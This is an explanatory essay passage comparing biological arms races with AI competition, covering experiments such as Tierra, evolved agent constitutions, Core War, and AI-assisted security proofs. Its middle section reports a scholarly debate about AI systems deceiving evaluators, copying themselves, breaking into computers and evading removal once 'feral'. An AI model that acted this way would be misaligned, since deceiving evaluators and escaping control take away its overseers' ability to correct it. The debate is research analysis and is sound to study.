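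Evolution that reduces competition in this way is called *character displacement*. Peter and Rosemary Grant recorded a case on Daphne Major, an island in the Galápagos. During a drought in 1977, the medium ground finches with larger beaks survived best because they could crack the large, hard seeds that remained. The large ground finch, which is better at cracking those seeds, began to breed on the island in 1982. In another severe drought in 2003 and 2004, the two species depleted the large seeds. This time the medium ground finches with smaller beaks survived best, and the species' average beak size fell. Two droughts are a small sample and may have differed in other ways, but the reversal is what we would expect if a stronger competitor had taken over the large seeds.

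Forests are an exception to the rule, because trees of different species race each other upwards. Every tree needs light, and nothing can substitute for it. Tree species have partly diverged, with some using the light soon after a disturbance and others using it later, but they still need tall trunks.

### Do these races drive lineages extinct?

Dawkins and Krebs also suggested that rivalry within a species might help explain Cope's rule, the tendency of lineages to evolve larger bodies, and even the extinction of some lineages. Many heavily armed animals have died out. The giraffe family once included at least eight forms with elaborate head weapons, and only the giraffe and the okapi remain. All but one of the pronghorns, a group of horned mammals in the Americas, had died out by the end of the last Ice Age. Yet the horned family that includes cattle, sheep and antelopes has about 140 living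 species, more than any other family of hoofed mammals. Unarmed lineages also die out, and the climate was changing during many of these extinctions, so the loss of armed lineages is weak evidence that weapons were to blame.

Studies of living birds compare species more systematically, but their results conflict. *Sexually dimorphic swallows have higher extinction risk* found greater risk among swallow species whose males and females differ. An earlier study of birds found no detectable link between differences in plumage and a species' risk category on the international Red List. Neither study tested weapons, and both used estimated risk rather than actual extinctions.

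Theory allows for either result. If a few males can fertilise all the females, a population may produce as many young as before even though its males waste much of their energy on weapons. Competition may even help a species adapt if the healthiest males father most of the young. The danger is greater when traits that help males compete also reduce the number of young that females can produce.

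## What AI competition shares with coevolution and what it lacks

Companies that build AI respond to each other's improvements, as do attackers and defenders in computer security, much like species in an arms race. But these competitions may not end in the same ways, because the endings in nature depend on how newts, rabbits and stags inherit their traits and on what happens to the losers. Companies and computer programs differ from animals in both respects.

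### The conditions for carrying over a biological result

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems can meet all three. The second condition, inheritance, doesn't require genes or exact copying. A model trained from scratch still resembles its predecessors if developers reuse the architecture, data and training methods that worked before.

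George Price, who modelled animal fights with Maynard Smith, also found an equation for how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next. As Harris (2026) explains in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it has two parts:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + D

Here w is an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. D is the average difference between successors and the individuals they came from.

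Suppose that two AI models are equally common and score 50 and 70 on a test, and that the better one has three times as many successors. If successors score the same as their predecessors, the average rises from 60 to 65. If developers also make every successor 10 points better, the average rises to 75. Selection then accounts for 5 points of the gain and design for 10. In animals, the corresponding change between parents and offspring comes from random mutation and usually lowers fitness. A theory of selection can predict less by itself when more of the change comes from design.

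An arms race also requires reciprocal selection. A model that improves on a fixed test is not coevolving with anything, because the test does not change in response.

Finally, we need to know who is competing. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users and received its last version in 2022, while Microsoft moved to a new browser built on the same technology as its rival, Google's Chrome. Whether this counts as an extinction depends on whether we are counting browsers or firms. AI has even more levels. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, may act together because one company owns them. They suggest modelling competition between agents and between organisations at the same time.

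### Which AI contests meet the conditions

Computer security most clearly meets the conditions for coevolution. Attack methods vary, attackers reuse the ones that get through, and defenders update their protection in response. The philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that some computer viruses even change their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software. The competing parties are best treated as the methods of attack and defence, since the people on both sides usually survive a defeat and try something else.

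AI models vary, and developers build on the ones that work. But models coevolve only in some settings. Two programs that train by playing against each other coevolve, because each one's score depends on how the other plays.

Whether AI systems have anything like biological inheritance is more disputed. Paul Rainey, who studied *Pseudomonas* and its phage with Buckling, argues that today's AI systems persist and accumulate improvements without having descendants. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits. On this view, a company's main model is more like one person learning than a population evolving. This fits less well when a company lets anyone download a model, because thousands of people can then modify it and pass on their versions.

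Firms affect each other strongly, but Rainey notes that they do not ordinarily reproduce. Findings about coevolution can still apply to firms when they depend only on gains and losses. For example, the contest model of rival stags, which came from economics, gives the effort at which a rival does best, whether the rival reached that level through selection or by calculation. A separate argument is needed for findings that depend on kinship, such as the success of prudent phages among their own descendants.

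| Contest | Parties | Type of race | Biological endings to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems trained against each other | Model versions | Asymmetric if their roles differ, otherwise symmetric | Stalemate, cycling, and escape by one side if the roles differ |
| Computer security | Methods of attack and defence | Asymmetric | Stalemate, cycling, barriers, milder attacks |
| AI development | Firms | Symmetric | Limits on spending, withdrawal of weaker rivals, divergence |

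Some endings are possible only when the two sides of a race have different roles. Parasites can become milder because a parasite that kills its host too soon loses chances to spread. A developer has no comparable reason to spare a rival, since it may gain customers when the rival fails. Divergence, by contrast, works only between competitors in the same role. A firm can leave a crowded market for another product, but a defender can't avoid attackers by specialising in something else, because they will follow anything worth stealing. The same company can be in both kinds of race at once, competing with other developers while protecting its models from thieves.

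### How design, copying and small numbers change a race

A little more toxin doesn't save California's newts from the most resistant snakes, so selection can't gradually rebuild their defence. But engineers can work for years on a defence that is useless until they finish it. Design therefore makes a lead less secure and can restart a race that would have stalled in nature. Foresight can also help end a race, because developers can see a wasteful stalemate coming, though none of them gains by stopping alone.

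Harris models a more extreme case, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive, which is the measure of that system's fitness. Suppose that system A has a fitness of 10 but its successors each have a fitness of 1, while system B has a fitness of 2 and its successors each have a fitness of 3. After five generations, A's line has grown tenfold and B's 162-fold. In the long run, a system's success depends on designing successors that are themselves good at design, and its immediate fitness matters little.

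Average fitness can even fall in this model. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. But the systems in the model do not adjust their designs in response to each other or to people. The model therefore leaves out coevolution, and we can't use it to predict how an arms race between such systems would end.

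Another large difference is that a firm can copy a rival's method, as Microsoft did with its browser, while a snake cannot copy a newt's genes. Copying keeps rivals evenly matched, and in the contest model this makes them spend more.

Copying also reduces the reward for each advance. Suppose an improvement costs a firm $50 million to develop and earns it $10 million a month until rivals copy it. If copying takes a year, the firm gains $70 million, but if it takes three months, the firm loses $20 million. Fast copying should keep rivals close together, but it may also slow the race by discouraging firms from developing improvements.

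Copying also matters in security. Goodman and Ewald consider barriers in social systems fundamentally different from biological ones, because information in social systems spreads through imitation and learning. A phage mutation that overcomes a defence spreads only as fast as the phages carrying it multiply, whereas one hacker can teach a new technique to thousands of others. Defenders can share a repair just as quickly, and a program that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

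Firms can also make binding agreements, so they could in principle maintain restraint that selection would undo among stags. Such agreements are easier with few competitors, but having few competitors also makes selection unreliable. Suppose a careful firm has a 45% chance of surviving a downturn and a reckless one 55%. Among thousands of firms, the reckless share would almost certainly rise. With only one firm of each kind, the reckless one has about a 30% chance of being the sole survivor and the careful one about 20%. With so few firms, the outcome depends heavily on luck and on the decisions of a few people.

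A species' particular combination of genes is usually lost when it goes extinct, but when an AI firm closes, rivals can hire its engineers and buy its models, so what made it competitive may survive. Any careless methods that made the firm dangerous can also remain in use elsewhere.

### Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because competition may weaken safety measures until natural selection becomes a dominant force in AI development, and natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He imagines a company that changes its AI agents' instructions from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". The agents then have more options, so they outperform those of stricter companies, and other companies copy them.

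Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that helps an AI system's information spread, often at others' expense. An AI that takes over a worker's job can count as selfish even if it is perfectly obedient. Selection will easily favour selfishness in this sense, but to conclude that people will lose control, Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that selection favours deceiving people and seeking power.

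Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that outcomes depend on who controls reproduction. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has made dogs tamer. They consider AI systems domesticated as long as people decide which ones to keep, and companies and customers mostly want them helpful and obedient. The danger would come if AI systems went *feral*, reproducing without human supervision.

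In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the journal *PNAS*, but were much more worried. They contrasted "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. One of their ecosystem examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and arms races evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

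They also argue that current research is moving towards such a system, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, so this is still breeding. He is right that people set the goal, but they do not choose the changes that achieve it.

The two sides disagree about whether breeding is safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which have little effect on how easy the animals are to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that this will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. His example shows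 that more skill does not automatically make a system harder to control, but it is weak evidence about agents that can run code and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves.

Boudry also argues that having many breeders makes a single selfish type of AI less likely, just as many owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. The argument works if the breeders want different things, but in a competitive market they may want some of the same things, such as agents that need little supervision.

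In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* that developers judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that dog breeders also selected on behaviour, without understanding genetics. But AI systems operate at a different scale. If a system fails badly in one task out of a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing the problem. If its copies then perform 100 million tasks a day, they will fail about 100 times a day.

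The dispute over deception depends on what selection acts on. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because successful deception would not affect its future spread. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. But selection could still favor deception before deployment, because developers are more likely to keep parameters that make a model look better to evaluators than it is, whether or not the model has any interest in surviving.

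In Harris's model, when deceiving evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception as well as real capability. A system with a real value of 9 that misleads evaluators into adding 2 points will beat an honest system worth 10. Boudry replies that companies retrain models that deceive people, but they can do this only when they notice the deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling a human judge, though a system could still score well on the task and do harm elsewhere.

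No paper in this exchange shows that AI systems are already evolving in the wild. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so, but acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. An ecosystem scenario would also need copies that keep reproducing outside human control and pass on differences that affect their spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to have measurable criteria for deciding when a system has become evolvable.

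Both sides accept that if AI systems did go feral, imperfect attempts to remove them would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry nevertheless expects a lasting arms race without a permanent winner, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and viruses often become milder.

The biological evidence is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. Myxoma virus became milder but still killed most of the laboratory rabbits it infected, and some later strains were about as deadly as the original. Parasites rarely kill every host, because they run short of hosts to infect, but this protection fails when they can survive another way. A feral AI that competed with people for electricity and computers would not necessarily decline as people lost. He mentions a similar case in nature, the large Ice Age animals that humans drove extinct, but expects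 people to have obedient AI systems on their side.

### Mutualism and a shared evolutionary individual

Some biologists compare AI to a partner instead of a domestic animal. Goodman and Ewald explain how a parasite can become a permanent partner once it can spread only from its host to the host's offspring. A return to parasitism is then unlikely, because more mutations can damage the machinery for spreading to other hosts than can restore it. As far as they know, no mitochondrion, the energy-producing part of a cell that descends from a free-living bacterium, has ever become a parasite again.

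Companies supply the same AI model to millions of unrelated people, and its spread does not depend on whether those people have children. Users can still favour helpful systems by abandoning bad ones, as a host can admit only useful partners, but only if they can tell which systems help them. Rainey thinks a partnership with AI that reproduces independently would require policing, sanctions or this kind of partner choice.

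Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg go further and ask whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once merged to form the complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists the early signs they see: AI influences people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people increasingly depend on AI for memory and decisions.

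These signs show dependence, but the argument's key premise is that human–AI pairs vary, reproduce and pass on their differences, because natural selection can act on them only if they do. Rainey imagines a society that gives each child an AI derived from the ones its parents used. That would meet the condition, but companies replace their models far more often than once a human generation. Unless the inherited AI kept what was distinctive about the parents' version through those updates, the pairs would pass on few differences for selection to act on.

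Businesses could change faster. Rainey suggests that a company might store its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system that others could copy into a new company with new staff. The copies would resemble the original, so firms would have the inheritance they now mostly lack, and competition could favour those that copy themselves most reliably. These companies would probably select, train and keep staff according to how well they followed the AI's routines. People could then become like mitochondria in a cell, essential to the company but no longer in control of it.

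## Experiments with AI systems that evolve against each other

Biologists rarely see an arms race end in the wild. Programmers can save every version of two competing programs, rerun any contest and watch it to the end. They also choose the rules, and in several experiments the rules largely determined how the contest ended.

### Parasites that nobody designed

Tierra, a simulated world of competing programs, began with one program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself. The biologist Thomas Ray put this program into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and made copying slightly unreliable. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors.

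*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) reports that parasitic programs usually appeared within a few million executed instructions. One had only 45 instructions and lacked copying code, so it ran a neighbour's. Hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a parasite with 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Some hosts then evolved to take over the processor of any parasite that used their code and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct.

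Until then, rarity had protected the hosts much as it protects impalas. Parasites could search for copying code only within a few hundred instructions, so when hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to reproduce and the hosts recovered. Ray (1996), in *immunity*, also describes hosts that freed themselves of parasites through immunity, only for parasites to return later with a way past the defence.

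Two whole communities also died out, shortly after their dominant programs had grown from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the rate of copying errors unchanged, so longer programs were more likely to be copied with an error. At one error per 1,000 instructions, the higher of his usual rates, about 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with about 75% for a 1,400-instruction program. Ray suspects that the long programs could no longer reproduce accurately. This looks like evolutionary suicide, although he did not show that selection had favoured the longer programs.

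Nobody planned these endings, but they depended on how Tierra worked. Rarity protected hosts only because the parasites could not copy themselves, so a shortage of hosts would not limit a program that had its own copying code.

### What it takes to start a race

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows that two opponents can share a world without coevolving. The study evolved rules for teams of language-model agents. Each team follows a *constitution*, a ranked list of plain-English rules such as "gather needed resources when empty-handed". In each generation, a language model rewrites one team's constitution and then the other's, and the search favours versions that score well against the current opponent.

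In one of their two games, played on an 8-by-8 grid, a Blue team and a Red team of three agents each collect wood, stone and gems for their own building projects. They can also attack and steal. In a first test, the researchers kept Blue's constitution fixed and let Red's evolve for 30 generations. Red started with rules for sabotage and hoarding. Red's score depended on its building progress, its members' survival and how rarely they attacked each other.

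Red mostly gave up sabotage and built instead. Its score rose from 0.483 to a peak of 0.602, while Blue's stayed between 0.65 and 0.73. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088).

To see why, suppose a raid takes up time in which Red would have earned 0.05 points and lowers Blue's score by 0.30. If Red is scored only on its own points, the raid lowers its score by 0.05, so selection works against raiding. If Red is scored on its lead over Blue, the same raid raises its score by 0.25. Kumar and colleagues therefore switched to scoring each team on its lead. When both teams then evolved, Blue led at first, Red caught up, and Red's average lead over 30 generations was −0.005, which is practically zero.

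The first test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Blue could not evolve in it. It shows that Red had no reason to attack, but not what two evolving teams would have done. In pilot runs where both teams evolved under the original scoring, both scores fell towards zero within 15 generations. Outside an experiment, nobody chooses the scoring rule, so whether an arms race starts depends on whether one side gains when the other loses. For example, a thief gains from the victim's loss, but two firms with different customers may not gain from each other's losses.

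An arms race can also fail to start because one model plays both sides. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to write programming problems and solve them. It settled on problems that it could almost always solve, and by step 100 some required little more than multiplying a number by three. Splitting the work between a "teacher" that sets problems and a separate "student" that solves them prevented this, even with only one teacher and one student.

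The opponent's ability matters too. In the game in *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), an attacker sends units down a ten-lane board towards four defenders. The attacker chooses each unit's speed, health and weapons, and the defenders move sideways and shoot. Hill trained the two sides together for 500 games, then repeated the training with one side learning and the other acting at random. The table gives the share of games in which each tactic appeared, averaged over 100 runs.

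| Tactic | Both sides learning | Opponent acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders spread across lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% |
| Attacker sends units down both edges | 94.0% | 13.7% |
| Attacker sends one unit behind another as a shield | 98.2% | 21.2% |

The attacker used its two tactics more against defenders that learned, partly because those games lasted longer. It took 83 steps on average to beat them, compared with 14 for random defenders. But it also used the tactics about four times as often per step.

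Hill concludes that the tactics came from each side adapting to the other. The experiment cannot quite establish this, because a random opponent is incompetent as well as unchanging. A skilled opponent that had stopped learning might have produced the same tactics, at least for a while. Phage researchers have a better control because they keep adding ancestral bacteria, which are ordinary living bacteria.

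The attacker's training against random defenders resembles an arms race in which one side is too far ahead. The attacker already won with simple units, so better tactics brought little extra reward, much as a snake that no local newt can harm gains little from more resistance. The same should hold outside the game wherever an opponent is too weak to be a challenge.

The outcome was less clear when both sides learned. Stronger units used disproportionately more of the attacker's energy. This could eventually have produced a stalemate, but Hill did not test that by varying the energy requirements. Hill describes a continuing cycle of tactics and counter-tactics, but the published curve of rising and falling survival times is an illustration, not data from a run. All four tactics were also common at the end of training, which looks more like accumulation than cycling.

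### Reaching parity and trading the lead

Kumar and colleagues did not need to change the scoring in their other game, because both teams draw on the same pool of money. Six agents, three on each team, decide how much to contribute in each of 20 rounds. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six. Each unit contributed returns 0.25 to every agent, so the contributor loses 0.75 while the other five gain 1.25 between them. Agents can also punish each other by paying 0.3 units to take 1 away.

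Blue's first constitution called for generous contributions and punishment of free-riders, while Red's called for small contributions and false promises of large ones. Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red's from 0.177 to 0.782. Red had caught up by generation 18, and the scores stayed close after that. Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2 and 3 ended at nearly the same level.

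Red and Blue had equal scores, and both gained. This is closer to a parasite becoming a mutualist under the pressure of punishment than to a stalemate, in which both sides lose by having armed. Kumar and colleagues think Red learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment, while Blue learned that punishment keeps contributions high.

The scoring formula may also have helped to produce this ending:

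score = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P measures how fully the pool is used, V is the share of the team that survives, and C is the rate of free-riding within the team. Nobody can die in this game, so V is always 1 and the highest possible score is 0.8. Both teams finished just below that. Their scores may have been level because both were near the maximum, not because each team held the other in check. The formula also penalises free-riding within Red, so Red's score rises when its members free-ride less, whatever Blue does.

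However, the formula does not seem to describe every run. In one, Red's goal was to make Blue's score as low as possible, and no parity emerged. Red started with a rule never to contribute and still scored up to 0.82. Blue's score averaged about 0.20 in the 21 generations with usable results, although the game and its punishments were unchanged. Parity should therefore extend to rivals who need the shared resource, but not to an opponent who only wants to do damage.

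In the main experiment of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, four teacher models set problems for four student models, and the two groups took turns in the lead over 200 training steps. The teachers' problems became too hard for the students, the students caught up, and the teachers then produced harder ones. All eight models were small sets of adjustable weights added to the same unchanging language model. Every ten steps, altered or combined copies of the best models replaced the weakest quarter of each group.

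The problems also became longer and more complex, and the models improved on tests they had not trained on. On one set of recent competition problems, the eight models averaged 27.0%, compared with 17.3% for the single model that wrote its own problems. This resembles the escalating phase of the *Pseudomonas* experiments. The escalation stopped because the training run ended, so we can't tell whether it would have given way to a stalemate or to fluctuating selection.

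Two rules helped keep the sides balanced. The system tended to pair teachers with students of similar ability, which prevents the large gaps at which selection fades. It also gave a teacher nothing for a valid problem that the student never solved. Each student made eight attempts, and otherwise the teacher's reward was the share that failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the teacher's expected reward is

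(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

The second term removes the reward for problems that defeat all eight attempts. The average reward peaks at about 0.65 when q is about 0.26. It is 0.29 for a harder problem, with q at 0.05, and about 0.50 for an easier one, with q at 0.5.

A teacher therefore does best with problems the student solves about a quarter of the time, just as myxoma virus spreads best at an intermediate virulence. Most real attackers have no such reason to let their victims win. The same balance could still appear wherever a developer uses one model to train another, but the researchers tested only one underlying model, and only on problems a computer can check.

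### Information and coordination

Kumar and colleagues returned to the grid and changed what the teams could observe and how attacks worked. Each of the four runs in the table lasted 30 generations and scored evolving teams on their lead over the opponent.

| Which teams evolved | Conditions | Red's lead over Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | Ordinary attacks | −0.27 on average |
| Red only | Attacks work well only with an ally nearby | −0.66 on average |
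| Both | Each team observes all six agents | +0.27 in the last generation |
| Both | Red observes all six, Blue only its own three | +0.42 in the last generation |

Limiting Blue's information changed who led for most of the contest. When both teams could observe everyone, Blue was generally ahead until generation 24. When Blue could observe only its own agents, Red led in 25 of the 30 generations, starting with the first. This resembles one side moving out of reach, because Blue struggled to evolve a defence against tactics it could not fully observe. The advantage would probably carry over to other contests, but only for as long as the information stayed hidden.

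The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers ran each condition only once and judged each constitution on only two games. With Blue's view restricted, Red's lead fell from 0.50 in generation 20 to 0.11 in generation 25, so the number of generations in which Red led is better evidence than its final lead.

Blue was already ahead, and requiring coordination made its lead much larger. A lone attack succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, while an attack with an ally next to the target succeeded 60% of the time. Red's constitutions evolved to bring attackers together, but the agents could not see who belonged to which team and rarely managed it.

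In Goodman and Ewald's terms, the requirement was a restraint and not a barrier, because coordinated attacks still worked. Part of its effect may have come simply from weakening lone attacks. Real defenders can make attackers do several things at once, but this will protect them less against agents that coordinate well.

### When the search fails before the race ends

Blue's fixed constitution kept its lead for all 30 generations of ordinary attacks. The researchers then tested a 20-line program, written by hand, that sent each Red agent to attack the nearest opponent, and it killed every Blue agent by turn 8. Blue had seemed safe because the search never found this simple attack, much as some bacteria seemed safe until their phage acquired its fourth mutation. The search used an open language model from 2025, and a stronger one might have found the attack.

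In another run, Red seemed to lose its weapons. Its only goal was to reduce Blue's score, so its fitness was 1 minus that score. Fitness reached 0.871 in generation 5 and then fell to 0.508 by generation 30, while rules for productive work reappeared in Red's constitution. Red faced no penalty for attacking, whereas a biologist who saw an animal lose its weapons might suspect that they had become too great a burden.

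The main cause seems to have been that two games per constitution were too few to measure fitness reliably, so a poor attacker could look good through luck. When Kumar and colleagues used five games, Red remained a strong attacker throughout and ended with a fitness of 0.825. Extending the two-game search to 60 generations did not solve the problem, since fitness reached 0.917 in generation 23 and then fell to 0.516. The researchers also suspect that the language model tends to add constructive rules.

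This ending would be unreliable outside the experiment, because an attacker with the resources to run more tests can avoid it. Selection in nature also weakens when luck has a large effect on survival, but bacteria cannot choose to run more tests.

### Did the Core War programs converge?

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI used a language model to evolve warriors. (This is not the Kumar of the constitutions experiment.) Each of their 96 runs started with a different human-written warrior. In every round, the model wrote and altered programs to find one that did well against the earlier winners, which never changed.

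On average, warriors evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or tied only 28% of human-written warriors. As warriors evolved over successive rounds against a growing set of opponents, they did better against human-written warriors they had never faced. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they could beat, but not in their code, so the runs seem to have found different ways of doing similar things. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary for general readers, compares this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

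The warriors did not fully converge even in behaviour. The trend towards convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. Their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds.

Change within each run also slowed, partly because of the experiment's design. The newest opponent is one of three in round 3 but would be one of thirty in round 30, so beating it would affect a newcomer's score much less. The slowdown therefore may not mean that a stalemate was approaching. The design does not explain why separate runs became more alike, a result that surprised the researchers. The reason may be that a few general strategies work well in Core War, which may not be true of other games.

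Training against more past winners also reduced cycling. The researchers counted sets of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They found 77% fewer when newcomers trained against up to ten earlier winners than when they trained against only the latest one. A warrior that can no longer beat old opponents scores badly if it still has to fight them. Phages in the wild face no such penalty, because the bacteria of past years are mostly gone.

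A developer can suppress cycling in training by keeping old opponents, but in open competition the opponents change too, and old ones may disappear. The runs against only the latest winner are probably a better guide to open competition, though the two sides in those runs did not evolve at the same time. Sakana AI suggests letting many programs evolve together as a next step.

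## Attack and defence in AI-assisted computer security

Computer security is the contest involving AI that most resembles the one between predator and prey. Attackers and defenders have different roles, and each side has a reason to respond when the other improves.

A successful attack can ruin the victim, while the attacker usually loses little if it fails. By the life-dinner principle, defenders should therefore pull ahead. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, summarises the opposite view from security economics, that a defender must protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one. If a company has 1,000 points where an attacker might get in, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 37%. Attackers also have an advantage because a company may seldom face a serious attack, while a professional attacker faces defences every day.

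### Patches and filters as restraints

A *patch* is a change to a program that removes a known flaw, and a *filter* blocks messages or traffic that look like an attack. In Goodman and Ewald's terms, both are restraints, because they make attacks less successful but do not rule them out. Li argues that each patch redirects attackers without stopping them. Filters lose accuracy soon after people start using them, because attackers change the features that the filters detect.

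This could lead to cycling, in which defenders watch for common attacks while rare ones get through and become common. But defenders can easily keep their old filters, so an old attack is less likely than an old type of phage to become effective again.

Patching can reduce the number of flaws in a program without eliminating them. Suppose a program gains ten new flaws a month as programmers add code, and defenders find and patch 20% of the existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 50, because defenders then patch ten a month, as many as programmers add. If AI doubles the defenders' rate to 40%, the number settles at 25.

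So far, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic and about 50 partners began using an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within weeks. In a separate search of open-source software, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

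The delay matters because attackers can use similar models. Suppose both sides start work on a flaw on the same day and the patch takes two weeks. An attacker who needs two months is too late, but one who needs three days has 11 days to use the flaw, and longer against anyone who is slow to install the patch.

### Machine-checked proof as a candidate barrier

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a separate program checking every step of the proof. A test tries some inputs, while a proof applies to every input the stated property covers. If the property is stated correctly, varying those inputs doesn't help an attacker, so selection for better inputs stops, and the proof would be a barrier.

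Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic did this with a company called Theorem in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

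The method described in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts from *fuzz tests*, short programs that developers already use to feed a library random inputs and see whether it crashes.

1. The system combines a library and its test into one program, adding checks that turn an illegal use of memory into a crash.
2. It automatically writes the statement to prove, which is that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.
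3. Claude writes a proof, and a proof checker called Rocq accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched version.

A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but nobody needs to read them because Rocq checks them. The project covered 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

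Other projects also show that proofs now take less work. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, presents a small program for running JavaScript, the main language of web pages, with a proof that it does not crash on any input. One researcher guiding AI agents produced both in four weeks. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core encryption of the messaging service Signal. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a check on that result. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that it could not verify those versions.

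### What the proofs leave uncovered

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects to calling any software "formally verified", because a proof establishes only particular properties of the software. Well-known verified systems have had bugs.

A proof can miss a bug because the statement it proves is too narrow. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that lets a program read stored data in pieces. If 64 bytes are stored and the program asks for 40 twice, only 24 remain for the second read. The library copies 40 anyway, so the last 16 come from memory it should not touch. A fuzz test that reads only once never triggers this bug, so a proof that the test never crashes is correct even though the bug exists. Lim and colleagues want proofs to cover every permitted way of using a library. They have published suitable tests for 29 libraries as a challenge,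 since proofs about arbitrarily long sequences of requests are much harder.

Software can also do the wrong thing without crashing, such as when a website shows one customer another customer's account. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes these *logic bugs* as violations of the implicit rules for how software should work. Somebody has to write those rules down correctly before anyone can prove that a program obeys them.

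The proofs for the 123 libraries also depend on a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system, and they cover only programs that do one thing at a time. Such models can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that verifying a small operating system revealed 11 bugs in the system and one in the model of the processor.

The proofs do not cover human error. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to attempt a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This could have happened even if the bank's software had no bugs. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop the transfer.

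A proof can therefore block attackers at one point, but it only restrains them overall, because they can look for another way in. It also applies to only one version of a program, so developers need a new proof after each update.

### A model in which both sides build up their strength

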